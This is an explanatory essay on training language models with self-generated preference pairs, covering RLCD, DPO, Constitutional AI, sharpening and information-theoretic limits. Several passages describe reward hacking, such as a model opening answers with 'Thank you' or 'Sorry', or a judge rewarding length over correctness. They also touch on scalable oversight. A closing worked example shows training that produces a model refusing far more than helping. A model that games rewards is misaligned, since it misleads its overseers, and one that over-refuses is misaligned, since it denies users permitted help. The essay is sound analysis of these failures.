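# Can self-generated preference data be better than the person who wrote the prompts?

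## What self-generated preference data are, and what exceeding the designer could mean

In pre-training, a language model learns to continue text from a very large collection. Later training adjusts how the model behaves, and much of it uses preference data, which are questions that each come with two answers, one marked as better. Originally, people chose the better answer. Some developers now have the model write both answers, one under a prompt that asks for good behaviour and the other under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour or under no special prompt. They mark the answer from the good-behaviour prompt as better without anyone reading the pair. Pairs made this way are called self-generated preference data. The prompt designer is the person or team who writes the prompts, and a few lines of text may be most of what they contribute.

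Whether a model trained this way can be better than the person who wrote the prompts depends on what "better" means. It could mean at least four things, and some of them are much easier to achieve than others.

### One question under two prompts

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot how to ruin someone's reputation, and now wants to claim something offensive about that person. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, answer conversations like this twice. In the simplest form of their method, the words "(harmless response)" come just before the first answer, and "(harmful response)" just before the second. In one pair from the paper, the first answer calls the plan "a bad idea for multiple reasons" and warns of what it could do to the person's life. The second tells the user to go ahead, while admitting that nothing justifies the claim.

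The two answers form a preference pair, with the first as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one. They come from opposite prompts, a positive prompt that asks for a quality such as harmlessness and a negative prompt that asks for its reverse. The training data include only the question and the two answers, not the prompts, so the model has to learn to give the harmless answer without being asked to.

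### From pairs to a trained model

Training needs a way to turn "this answer beat that one" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). The probability that one answer wins depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a pair shows which answer is better but not whether either is good.

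A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the pairs. It is often a copy of the language model with a single number as its output. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training drives down the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher and large when the order is wrong. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. A penalty, multiplied by a number called β (beta), grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because the scores are only trustworthy for answers resembling those in the data.

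Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training. The best solution to the penalised problem gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solved for the score, this makes r equal to β log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the question and cancels when two answers to that question are compared. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

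−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The chosen answer should gain more probability relative to the starting model than the rejected one. Training gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

In the ideal solution with β = 1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against that other answer rise by a factor of about 2.7. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.1, which makes the factor e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. A small β therefore allows a large departure from the starting model. But the formula still multiplies by π₀ whatever β is, so an answer that the starting model would almost never write needs a very high score to become likely.

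DPO is still widely used. *Jais 2* (2026) describes applying it to a family of Arabic-centred models, using more than 200,000 pairs, and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models trained in a similar way.

### Who decides which answer is better

None of these formulas depends on where the label came from. In the oldest method, a person reads both answers and picks one. This gives people control over every pair, but it is slow. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that the method typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and that nobody can feasibly work out the combined effect of so many.

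An AI judge can do the comparing instead. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used the standard method, in which a model answers each prompt twice and a judge picks the better answer. A fine-tuned Mistral model answered 4,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle drawn at random from a written list. It failed to decide in about 25 cases per list. A weakness of this method is that two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good. For the conversation about the ruined reputation, Yang and colleagues also generated two answers under one neutral prompt. Both helped the user, and the judge still preferred one by 58% to 42%.

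Labelling by prompt skips the comparison and marks the answer written under the positive prompt as the chosen one. The two answers usually differ more, so the label is more often right, but only when the prompts work. If the word "harmful" has no effect and the model gives two decent answers, the pair still enters the data with one of them marked as worse. If the positive prompt also produces longer answers, training will favour length. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two prompts as alike as possible in everything except the quality in question.

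A method can also omit the negative prompt. One method in *EvoLM* (2026) gets the preferred answer by putting a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, before the question, and gets the other answer with a plain "You are a helpful assistant" prompt. A model writes the rubric, so the human designer influences the data less directly. Maiya and colleagues also label answers by the prompt that produced them, but their chosen answers come from a different model, GLM 4.5 Air, prompted with a written character description. Their data are not strictly self-generated, because some of the improvement could come from the second model's abilities.

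### Where labelling by prompt comes from

An early ancestor is context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced. The researchers used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The model behaved better with this prompt in its context, but the prompt took up space and computing time on every use. So they trained the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it had given with it. Training reduces the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between p₀(X|C), the original model's distribution over texts X given the prompt C, and p(X), the new model's distribution without it. The method uses no rejected answers; it only trains the new model to imitate the original model with the prompt in its context.

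Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published a year later, has two stages. The first starts with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. The model answers a question designed to draw out something harmful, then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a written principle. A pre-trained model then learns to produce the revised answers directly. In the second stage, the resulting model answers each question twice, and an AI judge picks the less harmful answer according to one of sixteen principles. Bai and colleagues mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning.

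The second stage is the usual template for AI-judged data. The first stage is closer to labelling by prompt, where the revised answer counts as better because the model was told to improve it. Bai and colleagues trained only on the revisions and did not use the originals as rejected answers. Opposite prompts produce a rejected answer as well as a preferred one. Context distillation has since grown into a larger family of methods. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes several in which a copy of the model is given a worked solution or feedback that the deployed model will not have, and the copy's predictions become the training target.

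### What the designer still supplies

People still shape the process when they don't label the data. Yang and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. They chose the questions, some 40,000 for each task, and the model that would answer them. They also removed many mentions of politeness from their phrases, because they had noticed that the model otherwise soon learned to begin its answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", an easy way to get a higher reward. For two of the tasks, a search over several settings, scored by the trained reward model itself, determined when training stopped. For the story outlines, the researchers chose a short run by hand after seeing longer ones do damage.

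Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that models they trained for too long became harsh, or answered almost any hostile question by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles helped. Corrections like these depend on someone noticing that the output has gone wrong. A designer who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one can still write "harmless", but could not have made the correction about politeness.

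The model writes both answers, supplies the facts in them, and interprets what "harmless" requires in a conversation the designer has never seen. It learned to do this in pre-training, from text by many people. Because the prompts contain so little, any argument that the data can exceed the designer has to start from what the model learned there.

### Four senses of "better than the designer"

First, a trained model may give better answers than the designer would. To measure this, the designer and the model answer the same new questions, and raters compare the answers without knowing whose is whose. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of blind comparison, although it compares a model before and after training. Three human annotators saw 150 anonymised pairs of answers in random order. Giving better answers is the easiest of the four ways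 to exceed the designer, and it may reveal little about the training. For example, if a designer who speaks poor Portuguese prompts a model that already writes it well, the model was ahead before training started.

A model may also be more accurate than the designer's own labels, because it can learn the pattern in the correct answers, while random errors have no pattern to learn. *LLMaAA* (2023) has a minimal version of the argument. If a labeller is right with probability p, above one half, and its errors are random, a student model that fits the labels perfectly will assign probability p to the correct answer. The student will then always be right if it chooses the more probable answer. However, real labellers make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a student can learn those too.

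Models trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones and measured the "performance gap recovered", which is the student's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student with correct labels 80%, the result is one half. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, the task closest to judging preference pairs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, which is how a student that starts at 60% could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher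 at 70%. To apply the test to self-generated data, the designer, who has labelled no pairs, must label a sample, and some more reliable standard must settle whether the designer or the model was right.

The comparison with the prompted model shows whether training was worthwhile, since anyone can easily put the positive prompt in front of a question. The test is a blind comparison of answers to the same new questions from the trained model without the prompt and the untrained model with it. Context distillation narrowly failed this test in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where people preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

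*Transcendence* (2024) gives a more general definition that leads to the same comparison. A model transcends the experts who produced its training data if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. With self-generated data, the best "expert" is presumably the model under the positive prompt. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on text from 100 simulated experts, who each had only 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the experts' errors were independent while their correct answers agreed. A single model answering under one prompt does not provide a group of experts with independent errors.

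Finally, the model may behave better than the prompt specifies, just as a new receptionist told only to be polite to callers would also refuse to read out a customer's home address. Measuring this requires testing good behaviour that the prompt doesn't cover, comparing the results with those of the untrained model, and judging whether the designer would endorse them. The fourteen conversations used as a prompt in 2021 contained no example of an assistant refusing to help with something harmful, but the prompted model still improved on tests of harmlessness. This happened before any distillation, so the improvement beyond the text came from how the model interpreted the prompt, not from the training.

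Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. A model could easily write better than its designer and still be worse than its own prompted copy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove something similar for a simplified class of learners with several imperfect supervisors. In that setting, beating the combined supervisors, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on correct labels do not imply one another.

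### Why a ceiling would matter

People can check most of what today's chatbots tell them, at least with some effort. Burns and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a model writes a million lines of complicated code and no human can reliably say whether it is safe to run. Human labels on such work would be partly guesswork. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI safety research, much of which has no clear test of success. Human approval does not show that such research is correct, and training for approval concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

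Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills that matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Self-generated data look attractive here because asking for a quality takes far less skill than recognising it. A designer who knows no chemistry can write "answer honestly" above a question about quantum chemistry, and that ignorance might not matter if the model can identify an honest answer. Burns and colleagues similarly hope that a weak supervisor need only draw out knowledge a strong model already has. Bai and colleagues' version requires the supervising model to keep pace with the model it supervises and to stay aligned with what people intend.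 If the designer's ability limits the quality of the answers or labels, the method stops working once models overtake the people who write the prompts. It would then be a cheaper way to train models that people could have supervised anyway.

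## What information theory says about a ceiling

The simplest argument for a ceiling is that a model can't learn anything from its own answers that it and its prompts didn't already contain. The data-processing inequality is the exact version of this argument, and it applies to self-generated preference data. But the limit it sets is not the ability of the person who wrote the prompts, and a model can improve a lot while staying below that limit.

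### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that someone who learns Y gains about X. If X is one of eight equally likely values, learning it exactly is worth three bits, and learning only which half it lies in is worth one. Now suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, perhaps with some random noise added. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A translator who works only from the French version of a Russian novel cannot recover a pun that the French version lost. The proof is short. The chain rule splits the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

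I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because Z has no other route to X, and the last term is never negative.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models trained on their own output. If the next model is trained only on data that the current one generated, it cannot contain more information about the task than the current one does. The paper calls such a loop information-closed.

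For self-generated preference data, let V be what the designer wants, S the prompt text (counting the chosen questions as part of it), M the starting model, D the preference pairs and M′ the trained model. The pairs come from S and M, and the trained model comes from M and D. If nothing else enters, then

I(V; M′) ≤ I(V; S, M) = I(V; S) + I(V; M | S)

I(V; S) is the information the prompt text gives about the designer's wishes to a reader who knows nothing else. I(V; M | S) is the information the starting model adds for someone who already has the prompt. It may be large, because pre-training used text by a great many people, some of whom wanted similar things. The bound is therefore the information in the prompt plus the information about human wishes already in the model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and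 Ozelim, 2026) gives the general form, in which observations and background information together limit what any procedure can output.

In this formula, a short prompt can be useful even if its words alone reveal nothing, because it can point to information the model already has. Suppose a company has two different house styles, each equally likely to be any of sixteen, and the designer writes "use our second style". Those words tell a stranger nothing about how to write, so I(V; S) is zero. A model that has information on both styles, but not on which one the designer wants, has three of the four bits needed to identify the right style. With the prompt, it has all four.

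The designer's skill doesn't appear in the bound. In the earlier example of a designer who knows no chemistry, V is the set of correct answers, and nearly all the information about it comes from the model. The inequality therefore doesn't cap quality at the level of the designer's own answers or labels. It also leaves room for a model to behave better than the prompt specifies, and I(V; M | S) measures that room.

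The prompted model consists of S and M, so it already has all the information the bound allows. A trained model that outperforms it must use the same information better. More rounds of training do not change this, since every later model still derives from S and M.

Training can also pass on much less information than the bound permits. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to recognise correct solutions. By accident, all the correct examples came from one family of models, which wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from another, which wrote tersely. The data contained information about correctness, but length was easier to learn, so the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving.

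### Having information and being able to use it

Mutual information takes no account of the work needed to use it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of n entries, all zeros except for a single 1, whose position a learner has to find. The list determines the answer completely. A learner with time to inspect only b entries, however, gains on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits

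Inspecting half of a list of 1,024 entries yields 5.5 of the 10 bits. Further inspection yields the rest, even though the list has not changed.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without seeing any human games. The rules of a game are short, and a reasoner with unlimited time could use them to work out the best move in every position. By the usual measures, the trained network therefore contains almost no new information, which is plainly an unhelpful way to describe what it learned. They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, though they add that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

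The data-processing inequality therefore places almost no limit on performance in chess or mathematics, but it matters more for human preferences. A model can work out what follows from values it has encountered, but no amount of computation will reveal a wish that the designer never expressed and the pre-training data gave no evidence of.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study one way in which a language model can use what it already has. Sharpening means shifting a model towards the answers that it scores most highly itself. For a question x, the sharpened model should give

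the answer y with the largest r_self(y | x)

where the self-reward r_self comes from the starting model alone. It could be the verdict the model gives when someone asks it to grade the answer. The theorems use something simpler, the log-probability log π₀(y | x) that the starting model assigns to the whole answer.

A model may not produce the complete answer it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, and starts with "No" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The most likely complete answer begins with "No" and has a probability of 40%, compared with 30% for each of the others. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every step, begins with "Yes" and so produces one of the 30% answers. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy,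 but finding the most likely complete answer is intractable in the worst case.

Training on samples can only help if the best answer turns up among them. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, which is the average, over questions, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is 5% on every question, the coefficient is 20, and it takes about twenty samples on average to see the answer once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coefficient. For long answers, this number can be extremely large. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely answers can avoid this requirement, but the proof assumes the class of models has additional structure.

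Huang and colleagues first tested the idea without any training. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model, a form of best-of-N sampling. Across seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science, this always beat taking one random sample. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one set of questions, but some combinations got worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the method favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning. Training on the selected answers then made some of the gain permanent. Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on its greedy accuracy by a relative 19% or so on a set of hard mathematics problems and by about 2% on an easier set. Both figures come from the best checkpoint during training, which inflates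 them somewhat.

So a model can outperform its starting point with no information from outside, and beating the prompted model would require just this kind of gain. But sharpening has a serious limitation. When training includes the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, sharpening with β = 1 reduces the right answer to 31%, and a smaller β reduces it further. The method worked in these tests because correct answers tended to be more probable than incorrect ones. A designer who wants harmless answers can't rely on this, since the most probable reply to a hostile question may well be hostile. Sharpening helps in that case only if the prompt first makes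 harmless replies more probable than hostile ones.

### When checking is easier than writing

Sharpening relies on a model being better at judging answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes. A verifier g, which may be the same model, scores them, and f_g is what remains after favouring the answers with high scores. Then

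gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of those it approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the 60 points between 40% and a perfect score, or a quarter.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of different sizes. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every checking method. For some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. When they paired different models as writer and checker, a stronger checker widened the gap, and a stronger writer narrowed it because the writer's remaining errors were harder to detect.

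The type of task mattered as well. On small sudoku puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 2% and gained nothing from checking its own answers. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 9%, and filtering its answers added 17 points. On 3,610 trivia questions, the larger model got 41% right, and filtering changed the result by less than a point. Checking a trivia answer seemed to require the same knowledge as giving it.

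Newer measurements complicate the trivia result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. They could often neither state nor verify obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers. They could verify but not state facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for well-covered facts.

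The two studies are compatible because the verifier had a different task in each. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model a candidate answer, as a user would. Song and colleagues had it choose among its own answers, and a model that never writes the right answer cannot choose it, however well it would recognise it. A model can also make recognition errors that self-checking would not reveal. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

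Labelling by prompt has no separate checking step, so the prompt itself has to bring out a better answer. This is plausible for harmlessness, since a model may be able to respond harmlessly but not do so by default. It is much less plausible for trivia, because writing "answer correctly" above a question won't supply a date that the model never learned. Davidson and colleagues treat judgements of taste as a separate class, where models can prefer a stronger model's writing without being able to match it. Many qualities that designers ask for, such as warmth or good style, belong to this class, and they are the hardest to measure.

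### What repeated self-rewarding converges to

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of sharpening to many rounds. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, scores each answer by its own current log-probability, and trains on the difference between the scores. The updated model then scores the next round. This is a simplified version of practical systems, which often have the model grade its answers in words.

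The theory depends on how confident the model is. The policy condition number is

κ_t = average over questions of 1 / π_t(y*_t(x) | x)

where y*_t(x) is the answer that the model in round t considers most likely. For the starting model, this is the same as the coverage coefficient. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 50% on every question has κ = 2. Long answers push the number up quickly: if the most likely word never has a probability above 80%, an answer of twenty words gives κ of at least 87.

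Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when this number is large. With n samples and a class Π of models to choose from, there are cases in which every method leaves the top answer with a probability of one half or less on a fraction of questions that is at least roughly

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

For T rounds they prove an upper limit. The fraction of questions on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

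(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here γ is the smallest margin between the top answer and the runner-up, and c is the smallest probability that the model assigns to its top answer on any question in any round. The κ₀ term represents the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, it is 121 times smaller after five rounds. The claim that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start rests on this decline.

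The claim is weaker than it looks, because the definition of c includes the starting model. If the starting model gives every top answer a probability of at least c, then κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the fading term is never larger than the permanent term, 1/√c. The bound after any number of rounds is therefore at least half the bound after one round. To show that repetition makes up for a poor start, the proof would need a value of c that covers only the later rounds and a separate argument that confidence rises.

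More basically, the theorem does not show that the model's answers improve. It defines failure as low confidence in the model's own most probable answer, and the proof never compares that answer with a correct one. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every question with complete certainty would have κ = 1 and never fail by this definition. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but expect useful learning to follow once the model is stable. Nothing in the reward makes that happen. In the ideal case, each round again raises the probabilities to a power, so the model becomes more confident in the answer it favoured at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

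The theorem does establish convergence to self-consistency. This is useful when a model's confidence correlates with its correctness, as it did in the mathematics tests of Huang and colleagues.

### Can an automatic check certify an improvement?

One safeguard is to test each new model and keep it only if it is better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) analyze this idea using the theory of computation in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. An agent is a program p, a proposed update is another program q, and J is their true score, which may be impossible to compute. A gate is a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects the update. They want the gate to be sound, meaning it accepts only real improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them.

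No gate can have both properties for all programs. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help, and hiding the gate's code only makes the bad case harder to find. The problem also remains if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals instead of judging each one.

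This result has little direct bearing on an ordinary preference-training pipeline, because it concerns programs that may run forever and requires the gate to be right about every one of them. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything is sound. Moser and colleagues also prove that a gate can have both properties, relative to a time-limited score, if it stops each test after a fixed number of steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, as practical pipelines already do. The self-defeating program then fails, because running the gate inside itself takes longer than the time limit.

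Moser and colleagues' result about time-limited tests is more relevant. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to finish any within the test's time limit, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another, which raises the test score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, the test score has risen every round to reach 5, and the true score has fallen to 5, without anyone trying to cheat. A preference pipeline whose test set contains only short conversations could go wrong in the same way, if each round improved short replies at the expense of long ones. They recommend an occasional test with a larger budget, which would expose the loss.

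### How much has to come from outside

If an external signal E also enters the training, the original bound becomes

I(V; M′) ≤ I(V; S, M) + I(V; E | S, M)

The last term is the information in the signal that is not already in the prompt or the model. A person's choice between two answers can add at most one bit, so the 135,296 human comparisons in Constitutional AI could add at most about 17 kilobytes of information about what people want. That is tiny compared with a pre-training corpus, but a few well-chosen bits can matter a great deal, as the house styles showed.

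Several authors argue that lasting improvement is impossible without such a signal. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) take the strongest position in *Survival is the Only Reward*, arguing that the signal must come from outside the model, depend on what its actions cause, and be hard to manipulate. They say a second model acting as a checker does not qualify. In their demonstration, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code to free storage space in a simulated computer network, and they trained it only on the attempts that gained space. In separate test runs, the average space gained rose from about 5 gigabytes to 18 after one round of training, and to about 26 after twelve.

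This shows that an external signal can be enough for one task. It is not evidence that such a signal is necessary, because Dodgson and colleagues did not compare it with a model that selected its own attempts. They also say their design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, which is true only if storage space is the designer's actual goal.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks sources of feedback from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of itself. It finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the feedback ranks higher. The external-signal argument predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if improvement were simply easier to demonstrate in mathematics and programming, where formal verifiers exist.

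Li and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a signal is external if the model's current output doesn't determine it, so a fixed rubric or constitution qualifies. The signal can also be quite noisy. They had a judge score 1,000 answers sixteen times each against written criteria, and only 24% received the same verdicts every time. Training on those scores still worked because the errors were random. When the judge changes along with the model, its errors accumulate. One judge that wrote its own criteria and trained on its own verdicts ended up rejecting nearly everything, even though the answers it was judging had stayed the same.

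A written prompt is external by this standard, but the model's interpretation of it is not. In a single round of labelling by prompt, the same model interprets the prompt throughout, so the interpretation cannot drift. If each new model writes the data for the next, the same prompt may have a different effect in later rounds. Rereading the prompt in every round also adds nothing new, whereas fresh test results or human judgements can.

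The outside contribution doesn't have to be large. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that moves part of the way towards a fixed external source in each round. If it moves halfway in the first round, a third of the remaining distance in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, only 1% of the original distance is left after 99 rounds, even though the last steps are very small. If the steps shrink much faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the distance always remains. The source could also be a failed experiment or a proof checker instead of human text. A designer who reads some of the outputs and rewrites the prompt also supplies information from outside.

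## What a model learns from pairs made with opposite prompts

Unlike sharpening, training on pairs from opposite prompts can make a harmless answer overtake a harmful one that started out more probable, because the result depends on how the two prompts change each answer's probability. In the ideal case, we can calculate exactly what the model learns. It can end up less harmful than the prompted model, but the prompts' side effects grow along with the intended effect.

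### The score that best fits the pairs

Take a single question. Let P₊(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y under the positive prompt, and P₋(y) the probability that it writes y under the negative prompt. Now suppose an observer sees the two answers in a pair, a and b, but not the prompts. Either a came from the positive prompt and b from the negative one, which has probability P₊(a)P₋(b), or it was the other way round, which has probability P₊(b)P₋(a). The probability that a is the chosen answer is therefore

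P₊(a)P₋(b) / [P₊(a)P₋(b) + P₊(b)P₋(a)] = σ( log[P₊(a)/P₋(a)] − log[P₊(b)/P₋(b)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score

r(y) = log P₊(y) − log P₋(y)

The training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, so training moves the model toward this score, up to an added constant. An answer six times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one scores log 6, or about 1.8, and an answer equally likely under both scores zero. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, prove this step for chosen answers from the starting model and rejected answers from some other model, and the same argument works for any two sources.

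The score measures how strongly an answer suggests one prompt rather than the other, so it measures quality only to the extent that the prompts change quality. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) graded pairs by the difference between two such scores and wrote that it was "difficult to directly explain" why this works. They assumed that a word which makes an answer more harmless is also more probable under the positive prompt. The derivation above partly explains why the method works without that assumption, since their grade is the log-odds that the preferred answer came from the positive prompt and the other from the negative prompt, rather than the reverse. The assumption is still needed to show that the grade tracks harmlessness.

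### From the score to the trained model

The ideal solution to the penalised training problem multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β). Substituting the score gives

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · [P₊(y)/P₋(y)]^(1/β)

This result combines Won and colleagues' step with the solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Neither paper states the combined result for opposite prompts. The result applies both to DPO and to a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, as long as training finds the best solution.

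If the rejected answers come from the starting model without a prompt, P₋ is the same as π₀. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π = P₊, so training reproduces the prompted model exactly, as context distillation does. With a smaller β, training shifts the model further in the same direction than the prompt does. For example, when β = 0.5, an answer that the positive prompt makes twice as likely becomes four times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

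*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) proves a result of the same form for a related method, which runs for several rounds and pairs chosen answers written by people with rejected answers written by the current model. Once the model writes just as people do, every score is zero and learning stops. A fixed set of human answers therefore limits how well the model can perform, as the paper notes. Opposite prompts have no such stopping point in a single round, because the negative prompt keeps the rejected answers different from the chosen ones.

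Won and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. If the chosen answers come from the starting model π₀ and the designer wants to reach a target model π*, the rejected answers should come from a distribution proportional to π₀ · (π₀/π*)^β. They concede that sampling from this distribution requires already knowing the target. A negative prompt is in effect the designer's guess at it. They tested the theory on artificial models that choose among a fixed number of options, where the ideal distribution of rejected answers was easy to construct. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four competing training methods.

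### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a model can answer a hostile question with a refusal, safe help (such as advice on resolving the underlying dispute) or harmful help. The first three rows of this table contain invented probabilities for the starting model, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Model | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no prompt | 20% | 10% | 70% |
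| Starting model, positive prompt | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Starting model, negative prompt | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Trained on positive over negative, β = 1 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Trained on positive over negative, β = 0.5 | 81% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Trained on positive over negative, β = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% |
| Trained on positive over no prompt, β = 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2.5% |
| Trained on no prompt over negative, β = 1 | 34% | 17% | 49% |
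| Trained on no prompt over negative, β = 0.1 | 67% | 33% | 0.03% |

With opposite prompts and β = 1, harmful help falls to 9%, less than half the prompted model's 20%. If the designer cares only about harm, the trained model is better than the prompted one. This improvement required no outside information. The negative prompt brought out which answers the model associates with harm, and training used that knowledge along with what the positive prompt brought out.

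The other two columns show the drawback. The starting model refuses twice as often as it gives safe help. The positive prompt triples refusals but only doubles safe help, while the negative prompt halves both. Refusals therefore gain more than safe help does, and a smaller β widens the difference. The ratio of refusals to safe help is 3 to 1 at β = 1 and 4.5 to 1 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the value used in *Open Character Training*, it is about 115 to 1, so a designer who wanted a model that helps people safely would get one that almost always refuses.

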